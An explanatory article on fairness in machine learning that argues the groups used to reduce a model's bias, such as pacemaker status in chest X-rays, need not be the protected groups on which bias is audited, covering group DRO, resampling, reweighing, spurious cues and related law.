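# Why the groups used to reduce bias in a model need not be the groups on which bias is measured

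## What are groups used for in auditing and in correcting a model?

Bias mitigation means changing a model's data, training or decision thresholds so that the model performs more evenly across groups of people. Suppose a hospital has a model that flags a lung disease in chest X-rays, and its developers find in testing that it is right for 89% of men and 78% of women. To close the gap, they choose a mitigation method that requires each training image to be labelled with the correct diagnosis and a group. They could group the images by sex, since the gap is between men and women, but most methods would also run on groups based on hospital, the patient's age, whether a pacemaker is visible, or sex and diagnosis together.

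Sex is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, like race or age, across which unequal treatment is a legal or ethical concern. The developers use groups at three points. First, they audit the model by comparing its performance between the audited groups and reporting the disparities. Then they correct the model with a mitigation method that uses training groups to reweight the data or alter the model. Finally, because developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings, they use groups to choose which version to keep.

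Researchers often use the same groups to reduce a model's bias and to measure it, though nothing in the mathematics requires this. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), which compares eleven training algorithms on ten medical imaging datasets, uses attributes such as sex and age both as input to the mitigation methods and to measure fairness.

Ethics and law determine which groups an audit covers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices in the United States, has issued a nonbinding draft of its advice to manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft, as reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, recommends gathering evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, such as those defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age. A manufacturer whose device performs differently for women and men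 could not address that concern by reporting results for patients with and without pacemakers instead.

Training groups are good if the resulting model does better in the audit, and experiments can settle whether it does. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) vary the training groups while keeping the audited groups fixed, and they say explicitly that they do not advocate changing the groups used for evaluation. In their experiments, the audited groups were often not the best ones to train on.

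### Measuring a disparity

The table gives invented results for the X-ray model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 200 ill patients in each group.

| | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients the model flags | 170 of 200 | 140 of 200 | |
| Healthy patients the model flags | 80 of 800 | 160 of 800 | |
| Accuracy | 89% | 78% | 11 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
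| False negative rate | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.12 |

Accuracy is the share of patients the model classifies correctly. For women it is 78%, because the model flags 140 ill patients and clears 640 healthy ones out of 1,000. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any audited group, here 78%, and the accuracy gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracies, here 11 points. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients flagged as ill, and the false negative rate is the share of ill patients missed. A model satisfies equalized odds, a common fairness criterion, if both rates are the same in every group.

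Most diagnostic models output a score, and someone then picks a threshold above which the hospital treats the result as positive. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. If two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the ill patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

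AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so women and men can have the same AUROC but very different false positive rates. If a model raises every woman's score by the same amount, their ranking relative to each other and their AUROC stay the same. But more women without the disease now score above the threshold, so more of them are wrongly flagged as having it.

The accuracy gap has a different weakness, because a model can close it by getting worse for men. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Zong and colleagues cite earlier work which found that large vision models typically reach parity this way. They argue that the right measure depends on the use. When a hospital has a fixed number of intensive care beds, giving more to one group leaves fewer for another, so the gap between groups matters most. Diagnosing one patient correctly takes nothing from another, so for diagnosis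 they see a better case for measuring how well the model serves the worst-off group. Choosing between these measures is also an ethical decision, which developers cannot settle by tuning the model.

### Choosing between trained models

When developers compare models, the choice of measure can change which one ranks best. Suppose they have three candidates. The first is right for 89% of men and 78% of women, the second for 77% and 76%, and the third for 84% and 81%. With equal numbers of men and women, the first has the highest average accuracy, the second has the smallest gap between the groups, and the third has the highest worst-group accuracy.

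Developers make this choice on validation data, which they hold back from training. If those data have no group labels, developers can use little besides average accuracy. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured the effect on four standard benchmarks of images and text. With group labels in the validation data, worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% for standard training, which ignores groups, and 80.5% for group DRO, a mitigation method described below. When the researchers selected models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for standard training and 14.9 points for group DRO. Standard training therefore did better when models were selected with group labels (73.5%) than group DRO did when they were selected without them (65.6%). The researchers conclude that group labels matter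 more for selecting models than for training them. *Change is Hard* (2023), a later benchmark, cites another team's work in which the same cause led to a loss of over 20%.

The effect also appears in medical imaging. Zong and colleagues took models from standard training only, with no bias mitigation method, and compared three rules for selecting among them. The first picked the model with the highest overall AUROC. The second picked the model with the best worst-group AUROC among those where no group could gain without another losing. The third picked the model closest to a hypothetical one with the best observed AUROC for every group. On worst-group AUROC, the second rule had an average rank of about 1.5 out of 3, against about 2.5 for the first. This difference was statistically significant, and the second rule did not significantly reduce overall performance.

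### How training uses groups

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, works with a loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct label. The computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates the loss on each, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeated many times, this approximately minimises the average loss over all *n* training examples:

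$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, *x* for an input such as an image, *y* for its label and ℓ for the loss. A group with 1% of the examples gets 1% of the weight in this average, so the model can do badly on it without raising the average much.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a cue, a feature that a model can use as a shortcut to the label. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but need not hold where people use the model. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show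 a waterbird on land. A model trained the standard way classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

Resampling changes how often each example comes up. The computer first picks a training group, with equal probability for each, and then picks an example from within it. With *k* groups, the objective becomes

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

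where the expectation is the average loss within group *g*. Standard training has the same form, except that each group's weight is its share of the data instead of 1/*k*. If the groups in Waterbirds are the four combinations of bird and background, the waterbirds on land go from about 1.2% of what the model sees to 25%, and each of those 56 images comes up some 21 times as often. The risk is plain enough: the model may memorise them. Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy under resampling tends to peak early and then decline, so developers have to stop training in time. Discarding examples until every group is as small as the smallest one gave similar accuracy and held up better over long runs.

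Resampling fixes the weights in advance, by group size. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, sets them during training, by how badly each group is doing. Its objective is to minimise the loss of the worst-off training group:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for every group and adjusts the weights gradually, because they found that switching to the worst group at each step can make training unstable. After processing examples from a group, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by an exponential function of the loss, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and then updates the model in proportion to the weights. If two groups start at 0.5 each, with losses of 1.0 and 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, their weights after one round are about 0.52 and 0.48. Over thousands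 of rounds, the group with the higher loss gains most of the weight, until its loss falls and another group takes its place.

Group DRO stops helping when a large network fits its training data perfectly, because even the worst group's training loss is then close to zero and there is little left to reduce. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare. With an ordinary penalty on large parameter values, group DRO and standard training both reached 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty, which kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, group DRO reached 86.7% and standard training 37.8%.

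After tuning both methods, Sagawa and colleagues found worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 63.7% for standard training, 88.0% for resampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, resampling did slightly worse than standard training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. These gains may somewhat overstate the methods' benefit, because Idrissi and colleagues searched over more settings and got 85.5% on Waterbirds from standard training alone. In both papers, the researchers already knew the cue, built the training groups from it, and audited those same groups.

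Other methods alter the model itself. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) presents DomainInd, short for domain-independent training. A network for classifying images has an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called a representation, and a head, which turns the representation into a prediction. DomainInd has one encoder for everybody and a separate head for each training group. An image of a woman updates the encoder and the women's head, but not the men's head. Each head trains on only one group, so it cannot use group membership to tell the labels apart.

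For a new image, Wang and colleagues add up the outputs of all the heads and choose the label with the highest total; Alloula and colleagues describe a version in which the head with the largest output decides. Combining the heads improved accuracy in a test where Wang and colleagues had made colour a cue to an object's class. Standard training reached 88.5% accuracy, while DomainInd reached 92.0% with the summed outputs but only 88.9% when each image went to its own group's head, which had seen few examples of some classes.

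*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) presents CFair, a method meant to remove information about the group from the representation. Alongside the classifier, developers train adversaries, small networks that predict the group from the representation, and they train the encoder to make those predictions fail. CFair uses one adversary for each label. When the labels are ill and healthy, for example, training makes the representations of ill women more like those of ill men, and those of healthy women more like those of healthy men, while keeping ill and healthy patients distinguishable. If the match is perfect, any classifier that uses only the representation satisfies equalized odds.

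Using a single adversary for everyone has a limit, which Zhao and colleagues take from earlier work. If 40% of men and 20% of women are ill, and the representation contains no information about sex, the error rates for the two sexes must add up to at least 20 points. Matching men and women separately among the ill and the healthy removes that lower bound. CFair also gives equal weight to the error rates for ill and healthy patients, however rare the disease. In predicting income from census data, CFair at its strongest setting reduced the gap in error rates between men and women from about 12 points to almost zero, but overall accuracy fell.

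### Whether the label belongs in the groups

Resampling and group DRO use groups only as sets of examples to weight, so a group may contain a single label. The hospital's developers could therefore use four training groups: ill women, healthy women, ill men and healthy men. Drawing these groups equally often removes the link between sex and diagnosis. If 40% of the men and 20% of the women in the training data are ill, drawing the sexes equally often leaves both percentages unchanged, whereas drawing the four groups equally often makes both 50%.

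DomainInd and CFair cannot work with those four groups. In DomainInd, a head trained only on ill patients would learn to predict "ill" for everyone. In CFair, an encoder trained to make ill women look like healthy men would have to erase the signs of the disease. Both methods need ill and healthy patients in every group, so the developers would give them two groups, women and men. Alloula and colleagues described this difference and knew of no earlier paper that discussed it explicitly.

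The same holds for any attribute the developers might choose in place of sex, and it requires training data with both ill and healthy patients in each group. If every patient with a pacemaker in the training images were ill, a DomainInd head for pacemaker patients would learn only to predict illness, and there would be no healthy pacemaker patients for resampling to draw more often.

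## Why is correction usually done on the protected attribute?

When an audit finds that a model is less accurate for women than for men, developers usually correct it using women and men as the training groups. Alloula and colleagues describe the general assumption behind this, that to improve fairness for a subgroup, "this subgroup should be used in the bias mitigation process". They also describe a stronger belief, that using the audited groups is always the best way to make a model fair to them.

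Some notation shows how the two beliefs differ. Let *S* be the audited attribute, here sex, and let Δ<sub>S</sub>(*m*) be the accuracy gap between the sexes for a model *m*. Standard training produces the model *m*<sub>0</sub>, and a mitigation method with training groups *G* produces *m*<sub>G</sub>. The modest belief is that grouping by sex helps:

$$\Delta_S(m_S)<\Delta_S(m_0)$$

The stronger belief is that no other grouping helps more:

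$$\Delta_S(m_S)\le\Delta_S(m_G)\quad\text{for every grouping } G$$

Hospital developers who go straight from the audit to sex-balanced training, without trying other groups, assume that grouping by sex reduces the gap and that no other grouping reduces it more. Suppose standard training leaves a gap of 11 points, grouping by sex reduces it to 6, and grouping by pacemaker reduces it to 2. Then the first assumption is right and the second is wrong. If grouping by sex instead leaves the gap at 11 points or widens it, both are wrong.

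### Where the assumption comes from

Alloula and colleagues cite one source for the assumption, *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* by Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019). Mehrabi and colleagues define group fairness in terms of protected attributes and sort mitigation methods by whether they change the data, the training or the finished predictions. They write that most methods try to stop protected attributes from improperly influencing decisions, while others try to include people from sensitive groups. The survey does not state the assumption outright, but a reader could easily infer it because both the goal and the methods are described in terms of the protected attribute. The survey does not compare different choices of training groups.

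In one well-known case, an attribute other than the protected one explained the gap between groups. The graduate school of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. Within departments, however, women did as well as men and sometimes slightly better. The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that rejected a larger share of applicants of both sexes. Anyone trying to understand the gap had to group applicants by department as well as by sex.

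The failure of a simpler approach, hiding the protected attribute from the model, also supports the assumption. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this approach "fairness through blindness". It fails because other data often encode the same information. The paper cites a study in which researchers predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male Facebook friends, so deleting his own preference from his profile would have hidden little. Medical images have the same problem. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) cites work in which deep learning models identified patients' race from X-rays.

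The title of Dwork and colleagues' paper is easy to misread as advice to train on the protected attribute. By "awareness" they mean knowing which individuals are similar for the task at hand. They assume that someone, perhaps a regulator, has supplied a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two people, and they require that

$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)$$

Here *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each outcome for person *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, for example, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The rule does not refer to groups. In a separate part of the paper, Dwork and colleagues show how to force equal outcome rates for the protected group while still treating similar people as similarly as possible. They present this as a fair form of affirmative action. None of this is relevant to whether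 balancing the training data by sex makes a model more accurate for women. Their argument against blindness shows that deleting the attribute is not enough, but not what developers should do instead.

Software then made the protected attribute the convenient choice for correction. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presents a free toolkit from IBM whose users name the columns that hold the features, labels and protected attributes. The toolkit keeps the protected attributes attached to the data at every stage, so they are available for both measuring and reducing bias. In the web demonstration, a user picks a dataset, sees measures of bias for two protected attributes, chooses an algorithm to reduce bias, and gets a report comparing bias before and after mitigation.

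Fairlearn, a similar toolkit, follows the same pattern. The example in its *Get Started* guide passes a single variable, sex, to both the mitigation method and the function that reports the result. The corrected model gives a positive prediction to 15.5% of women and 16.6% of people overall, a much smaller difference than before. The example shows that the method can work on the attribute it uses, but does not compare that attribute with any other.

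Both toolkits were designed mainly for tables. Bellamy and colleagues note that fairness researchers mainly study structured data, and Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* says that its maintainers have not yet looked at using it on images or text. In a table of loan applicants, income and postcode each have a column, so a developer could group by either. A pacemaker in an X-ray is a patch of pixels, with no column to group by unless somebody adds one. The attributes that usually come with medical images are demographic. Zong and colleagues worked with age, sex, race and skin type, one at a time.

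### The case for grouping by the protected attribute

The best argument for the assumption is that a model sometimes performs badly for a group because its training data included too few of that group's members. Ferrante and Echeveste call such imbalance a major source of bias in medical imaging. Ferrante had already tested this with Larrazabal and others in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They trained models to diagnose chest diseases from X-rays, using two public datasets and three network architectures, and varied the training data from all men to all women. Performance consistently fell for whichever sex was under-represented. Because the researchers set the mix themselves, this is good evidence that imbalance can cause a performance gap between the sexes, and when it does, sex is the right attribute to act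 on.

Imbalance is also common. Zong and colleagues list it as a possible source of bias in eight of their ten medical datasets, and spurious correlation in only three. Mehrabi and colleagues cite a study of 2,399 people who had shared their genetic data publicly, of whom 2,098 were European and 50 African.

Still, Larrazabal and colleagues changed which patients the models were trained on, and a mitigation method cannot do that. Resampling would make a model train on those 50 African genomes more often, but it would add no information about other African genomes. This may be one reason mitigation on protected attributes has had disappointing results in medical imaging. Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models and found no method that improved on standard training by a statistically significant margin. Alloula and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen training groups partly explain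 this.

More data does not always help either. Fairlearn gives the example of a company that trains a model to screen job applicants. If the company has hired few women, the model may be less accurate for them. But if the features that predict men's performance are poor predictors of women's, collecting more records with the same features will not necessarily make the model more accurate.

A different argument concerns methods that build the reported measure into training. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, minimise

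$$\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\psi$$

where 𝓛 is the prediction error and ψ measures how strongly the predictions depend on the protected attributes. With λ at zero, the computer trains for accuracy alone. As λ grows, the predictions for different groups become more alike, until their distributions are almost the same. This is demographic parity, under which predictions are independent of the protected attribute. For a yes-or-no prediction, it means that the same share of each group gets a yes.

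Lee and colleagues tried this on records from COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. When they penalised only the difference between Caucasian defendants and everyone else, the gap between those two groups shrank, but the gaps between men and women and among the other ethnic groups remained. When they penalised all the attributes together, the average predictions moved closer together across all the groups. This supports the assumption, because the penalty helped only the groups it covered.

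The result depends on the measure, though. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that a model flags, and a model can flag equal shares of two groups while being much less accurate for one. In the invented X-ray results above, the model flags 250 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. If the developers reduce the women's total to 250 by no longer flagging 30 women who are ill and 20 who are healthy, the shares become equal, but the model misses 30 more ill women than before.

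| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men flagged | 25% | 25% |
| Women flagged | 30% | 25% |
| Accuracy for men | 89% | 89% |
| Accuracy for women | 78% | 77% |
| Ill women missed | 30% | 45% |

The difference in the share flagged is gone, but the accuracy gap has grown from 11 points to 12, and the model now misses nearly half of the ill women. A penalty on the protected attribute has the advantage of acting directly on the measure that developers build into the penalty, but it loses that advantage if the audit uses a different measure.

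Resampling and reweighting are less direct, since they change the training data and leave the model to respond. One of the methods in AI Fairness 360 is reweighing, which gives every combination of group *s* and label *y* the weight

$$w(s,y)=\frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

where *P* is a share of the training data. Take equal numbers of men and women, with 40% of the men and 20% of the women ill. Ill women make up 10% of the data, but would make up 15% if sex and illness were unrelated, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Each ill man gets 0.75. After weighting, 30% of each sex is ill, and sex no longer predicts the diagnosis.

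Bellamy and colleagues tested reweighing on three standard datasets of personal records, averaging results over 25 random splits into training, validation and test sets. On census records, where the task was to predict income and race was the protected attribute, reweighing made the models' predictions noticeably fairer with little loss of accuracy. Two of the four fairness measures compared error rates between the groups, so the improvement was not limited to more equal shares of positive predictions. Results on the COMPAS records were more mixed. All three tests used data from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that worked in training would also have worked in testing. The experiments therefore could not show what happens when a shortcut stops working.

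The last argument is a practical one, that developers can only group by what somebody has recorded. Alloula and colleagues name this as one of two reasons developers choose the groups they do, the other being ethical or social goals. Their own X-ray experiments needed pacemaker labels, which another team had made. Alloula and colleagues accept that outside such constructed settings, developers often have no extra labels and do not know what is causing a gap. Having only sex labels is a good reason to try grouping by sex, but it does not mean the method will work, and in several experiments described later the method did harm.

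### Measuring a gap and closing it

Some support for the assumption comes from arguments about measurement. Calculating a model's accuracy for women requires knowing, or at least estimating, which patients are women. Fairlearn's maintainers similarly say that if race is missing from the data, developers will struggle to assess how a model affects different racial groups. That is a good reason to record race, but it does not show which groups developers should use in training to close a gap between racial groups.

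Whether correcting on the protected attribute reduces bias depends on why the model makes more mistakes for one group. Suppose a hospital finds that its model does worse at one of its two sites because of a faulty scanner. The staff need to know which site each image came from to find the gap and to check that it has closed, but they close it by repairing the scanner. Balancing the training data between the sites might also help, but the gap alone is no reason to expect that.

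Developers need the protected attribute only for their test patients to measure a gap, but they need it for every training example to train with the methods described above. The version of the CheXpert chest X-ray dataset that Zong and colleagues used has 222,793 images. Choosing between trained models, which brought much of the benefit in Idrissi and colleagues' results, requires the attribute only for the validation data.

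The people who measure the gap need not be the people who train the model. Dwork and colleagues note that their approach could be used to check a classifier against information it never had. Similarly, a hospital could give its patients' sex to an outside auditor and withhold it from the developers. Even if the developers grouped the training images by pacemaker instead, the auditor would still need to know each test patient's sex, so the hospital would still have to collect it.

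### How the law treats the two uses

Discrimination law is largely about decisions that affect individuals, so it matters whether a developer uses the protected attribute in training or in the decisions themselves. Mehrabi and colleagues list the attributes protected by two American laws, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Both cover race, colour, national origin, religion and sex. The housing law adds disability and family status, and the credit law adds age, marital status and receipt of public assistance. A bank that sets different approval thresholds for men and women uses sex in every decision, whereas one that balances its training data by sex and then applies the same model and threshold to everybody uses it only in training.

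Mehrabi and colleagues describe a family of methods designed to use the protected attribute during training but not for predictions. Lee and colleagues note that an insurer in the European Union may not use gender as an input when setting a price, but that their penalty needs gender only in the training data.

Resampling, group DRO and CFair also use groups only during training, as does DomainInd when it combines the outputs of its heads. Some methods in AI Fairness 360 need the protected attribute to make predictions. Reject option classification, for example, gives favourable outcomes to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group where a model's predictions are least certain. An American employer would find that hard to defend, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex.

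Measuring a gap raises fewer legal problems than correcting it, and regulators sometimes ask for it, as the FDA does in its draft guidance on medical devices. Federal pressure to measure gaps has weakened in some areas. In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, under which a practice that treats everyone alike can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others. The order did not forbid companies from testing their models for such effects.

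How the law treats training groups is less clear, since these American statutes do not mention them. The nearest disputes are about university admissions. Zhou, Mareček and Shorten (2025) note in *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* that the Supreme Court allowed race as one factor among several in 1978, and that California's Proposition 209 later barred state institutions from considering race, sex or ethnicity in public employment, contracting and education. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. These rules all concern choices between applicants. A lawyer could argue that reweighting training data by race is a similar preference, or that it only makes a model more accurate for people it had served badly.

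The original 2024 wording of the European Union's AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process specially protected kinds of personal data, such as ethnicity and health, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They could do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose. The permission applied equally to detection and correction. Sex and age are not specially protected, but health data is, and that includes whether a patient has a pacemaker. A hospital that grouped its training images by pacemaker instead of by sex would therefore be using the more tightly regulated attribute, although its X-rays and diagnoses are already health data.

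## How can an unrelated cue create a gap between protected groups?

A model can be less accurate for women than for men without using sex in its predictions. It may rely on a cue, such as a pacemaker in an X-ray, that happens to point to the right diagnosis more often for men.

### How selection links a cue to the label

Suppose that pacemakers and lung disease are unrelated in the population, and that a hospital collects its training images from three places. A heart and lung ward supplies images of patients who all have both a pacemaker and the disease. A screening programme supplies an equal number of images of healthy people without pacemakers. At an ordinary clinic, half the patients are ill and half have pacemakers, with no link between the two. If 90% of the men's images but only 60% of the women's come from the ward and the screening programme, an archive of 4,000 images looks like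 this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with a pacemaker | 950 | 800 |
| Ill, without a pacemaker | 50 | 200 |
| Healthy, with a pacemaker | 50 | 200 |
| Healthy, without a pacemaker | 950 | 800 |

Half of the men and half of the women are ill, so sex alone does not help to predict the diagnosis. The presence or absence of a pacemaker helps a great deal, and more for men than for women. An image is aligned if this cue points to the right label, as when an ill patient has a pacemaker or a healthy one has none, and conflicting if it points to the wrong label. In this example, 95% of the men's images and 80% of the women's are aligned, the same proportions that Alloula and colleagues built into their four datasets.

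A causal graph shows where the link comes from. Call the diagnosis *Y*, the cue *A* and the audited attribute *S*, and let an arrow mean that one variable affects another. In the population, arrows run from *Y*, *A* and *S* to the image, because disease, pacemakers and sex all affect how an X-ray looks. No arrows connect the three to each other. The graph for the archive adds a variable, selection, for whether an image entered the archive, with arrows from *Y*, *A* and *S*. Developers see only the images that entered, and among those, a pacemaker suggests that the image came from the ward and therefore that the patient is ill.

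Two independent causes of the same outcome usually become related when an analysis includes only cases with that outcome. Statisticians call this collider bias. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) applies the idea to a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. In its causal graph, gender is independent of date and place, but all three affect a person's "access", which affects who appears in the dataset. Gender is therefore related to date and place within the dataset.

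A cue can come from the disease itself as well as from selection. Chest drains, for example, are more common in patients with a collapsed lung because they are used to treat it. Whatever the reason for the link, the size of the gap depends on how often the cue is right in each group and how much the model relies on it.

### Calculating the gap

Let *r*<sub>0</sub> be the share of aligned examples among men and *r*<sub>1</sub> the share among women. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on aligned examples and *c* its accuracy on conflicting ones, and assume for now that both are the same for men and women. Each sex's accuracy is then a weighted average of the two:

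$$\text{Acc}_0=r_0a+(1-r_0)c,\qquad \text{Acc}_1=r_1a+(1-r_1)c$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

$$\text{Acc}_0-\text{Acc}_1=(r_0-r_1)(a-c)$$

The first factor measures how unevenly the cue is spread, and the second measures how much the model relies on it. Suppose standard training gives 97% accuracy on aligned images and 55% on conflicting ones. The gap is (0.95 − 0.80) × (0.97 − 0.55) = 0.063, or 6.3 points. The developers then retrain the model to rely less on pacemakers, for instance by giving more weight to conflicting images, and the accuracies become 90% and 85%. The gap falls to 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075, or less than one point. To do this, the developers need labels for pacemakers and diagnoses, but not for sex.

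| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned images | 97% | 90% |
| Conflicting images | 55% | 85% |
| Men, 95% aligned | 94.9% | 89.75% |
| Women, 80% aligned | 88.6% | 89.0% |
| Gap | 6.3 points | 0.75 points |
| Either sex, 50% aligned | 76.0% | 87.5% |

On images like those in the archive, the second model is about five points less accurate than the first for men and less than half a point more accurate for women, which looks like levelling down. Developers who chose between the models by average accuracy on such images would keep the first. But at a hospital where pacemakers are statistically unrelated to lung disease, half the images are aligned, and the second model is 11.5 points more accurate for both sexes.

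The gap disappears if either factor is zero. If 87.5% of the images were aligned for each sex, the first model would be about 92% accurate for both. An audit by sex would find no gap, even though the model would still get 45% of conflicting images wrong. The gap can also reverse. At a hospital where 40% of the men's images and 50% of the women's were aligned, the first model would be 4.2 points more accurate for women.

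One way to check whether a gap arises because a cue is more common in one group is to test the same model on data in which the cue is equally common in both. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) did this with chest drains in *Slicing Through Bias* and no longer found a significant gap between men and women. They knew of no earlier work that had explicitly attributed a gap between sensitive groups to a shortcut that was not itself a sensitive attribute.

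Models vary in how much they rely on such a cue. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found an AUROC of 0.85 when every test patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and 0.77 when none did. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, and found a smaller difference, 0.840 against 0.812. It also found no notable difference between the sexes, as one would expect if the model relied little on drains. This is weak evidence, though, because some drain labels were wrong. Three of the five images the researchers inspected were labelled as having no drain but did have one.

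A model's accuracy can also differ between groups because the disease is more common in one than in the other. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) contains a proof of the same form, in which the accuracy gap equals the difference in prevalence times the difference between the model's accuracy on positive and on negative cases. If 40% of men and 20% of women are ill, and a model is right about 70% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, it is 4 percentage points less accurate for men even if it uses no cue. Alloula and colleagues ruled this out by making the label equally common in both groups.

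### When the model can recognise sex

The formula assumes that a conflicting image is equally hard whether it shows a man or a woman. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general condition. A variable explains a performance gap if, among cases with the same value of that variable, the model's scores and the true labels are distributed identically in both groups. Giving both groups the same mix of values then removes the gap. In the hospital's case, the variable would be the combination of pacemaker and diagnosis.

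Pfohl and colleagues show that such explanations can fail when a model receives the group as an input. If two groups differ only in how common the disease is, for example, diagnosis explains the gap for a model that ignores the group, but not in general for one that uses it. A model that infers the group from the image can behave in much the same way. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the prediction as a weighted sum of one rule per group:

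$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_s p(y\mid x,s)\,p(s\mid x)$$

Here *p*(*s* | *x*) is the probability that image *x* shows a member of group *s*. If the image makes the group obvious, one of these probabilities is close to 1 and the model can use a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, it has to use much the same mixture of rules for everyone. Jones and Glocker found that models could identify sex with an AUROC of at least 0.98 from chest X-rays, but only 0.64 from photographs of the back of the eye.

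They also tested whether this affects what models learn. In eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, they relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy before training. Where the group was hard to identify, with an AUROC below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. Where groups were easier to identify, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unharmed. This suggests that models learn partly separate rules for groups they can identify.

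In the hospital's archive, a model with separate rules for men and women would rely on pacemakers more for men. Among men with a pacemaker, the ill outnumber the healthy by 19 to 1, and among women by only 4 to 1. Suppose a healthy man and a healthy woman both have pacemakers, and the appearance of their lungs favours "healthy" by 10 to 1. If lung appearance and pacemakers are otherwise unrelated, the model can multiply the odds. It gets 19 to 10 in favour of "ill" for the man, which is wrong, and 10 to 4 in favour of "healthy" for the woman, which is right.

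With separate accuracies for the two groups, and the same share *r* of aligned examples in each, the gap is

$$r(a_0-a_1)+(1-r)(c_0-c_1)$$

so it can survive on a test set in which the cue is evenly spread. Alloula and colleagues' results for standard training show this in some datasets but not others. The validation data had the same uneven cue as the training data, while in the unbiased test set half of the examples in each group were aligned.

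| Task | Cue | Audited attribute | Gap, validation data | Gap, unbiased test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | Background colour | Colour of the digit | 5.2 points | 19.4 points |
| Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 11.6 points | 5.2 points |
| Toxic comment | Mention of gender | Mention of religion | 9.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |

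The simple formula predicts a gap of zero in the last column. The measured gap is close to zero for comments and hair, less close for X-rays, and clearly different from zero for digits. The figures are averages over only three training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points for X-rays and 8 points for digits, so the X-ray result in particular is uncertain.

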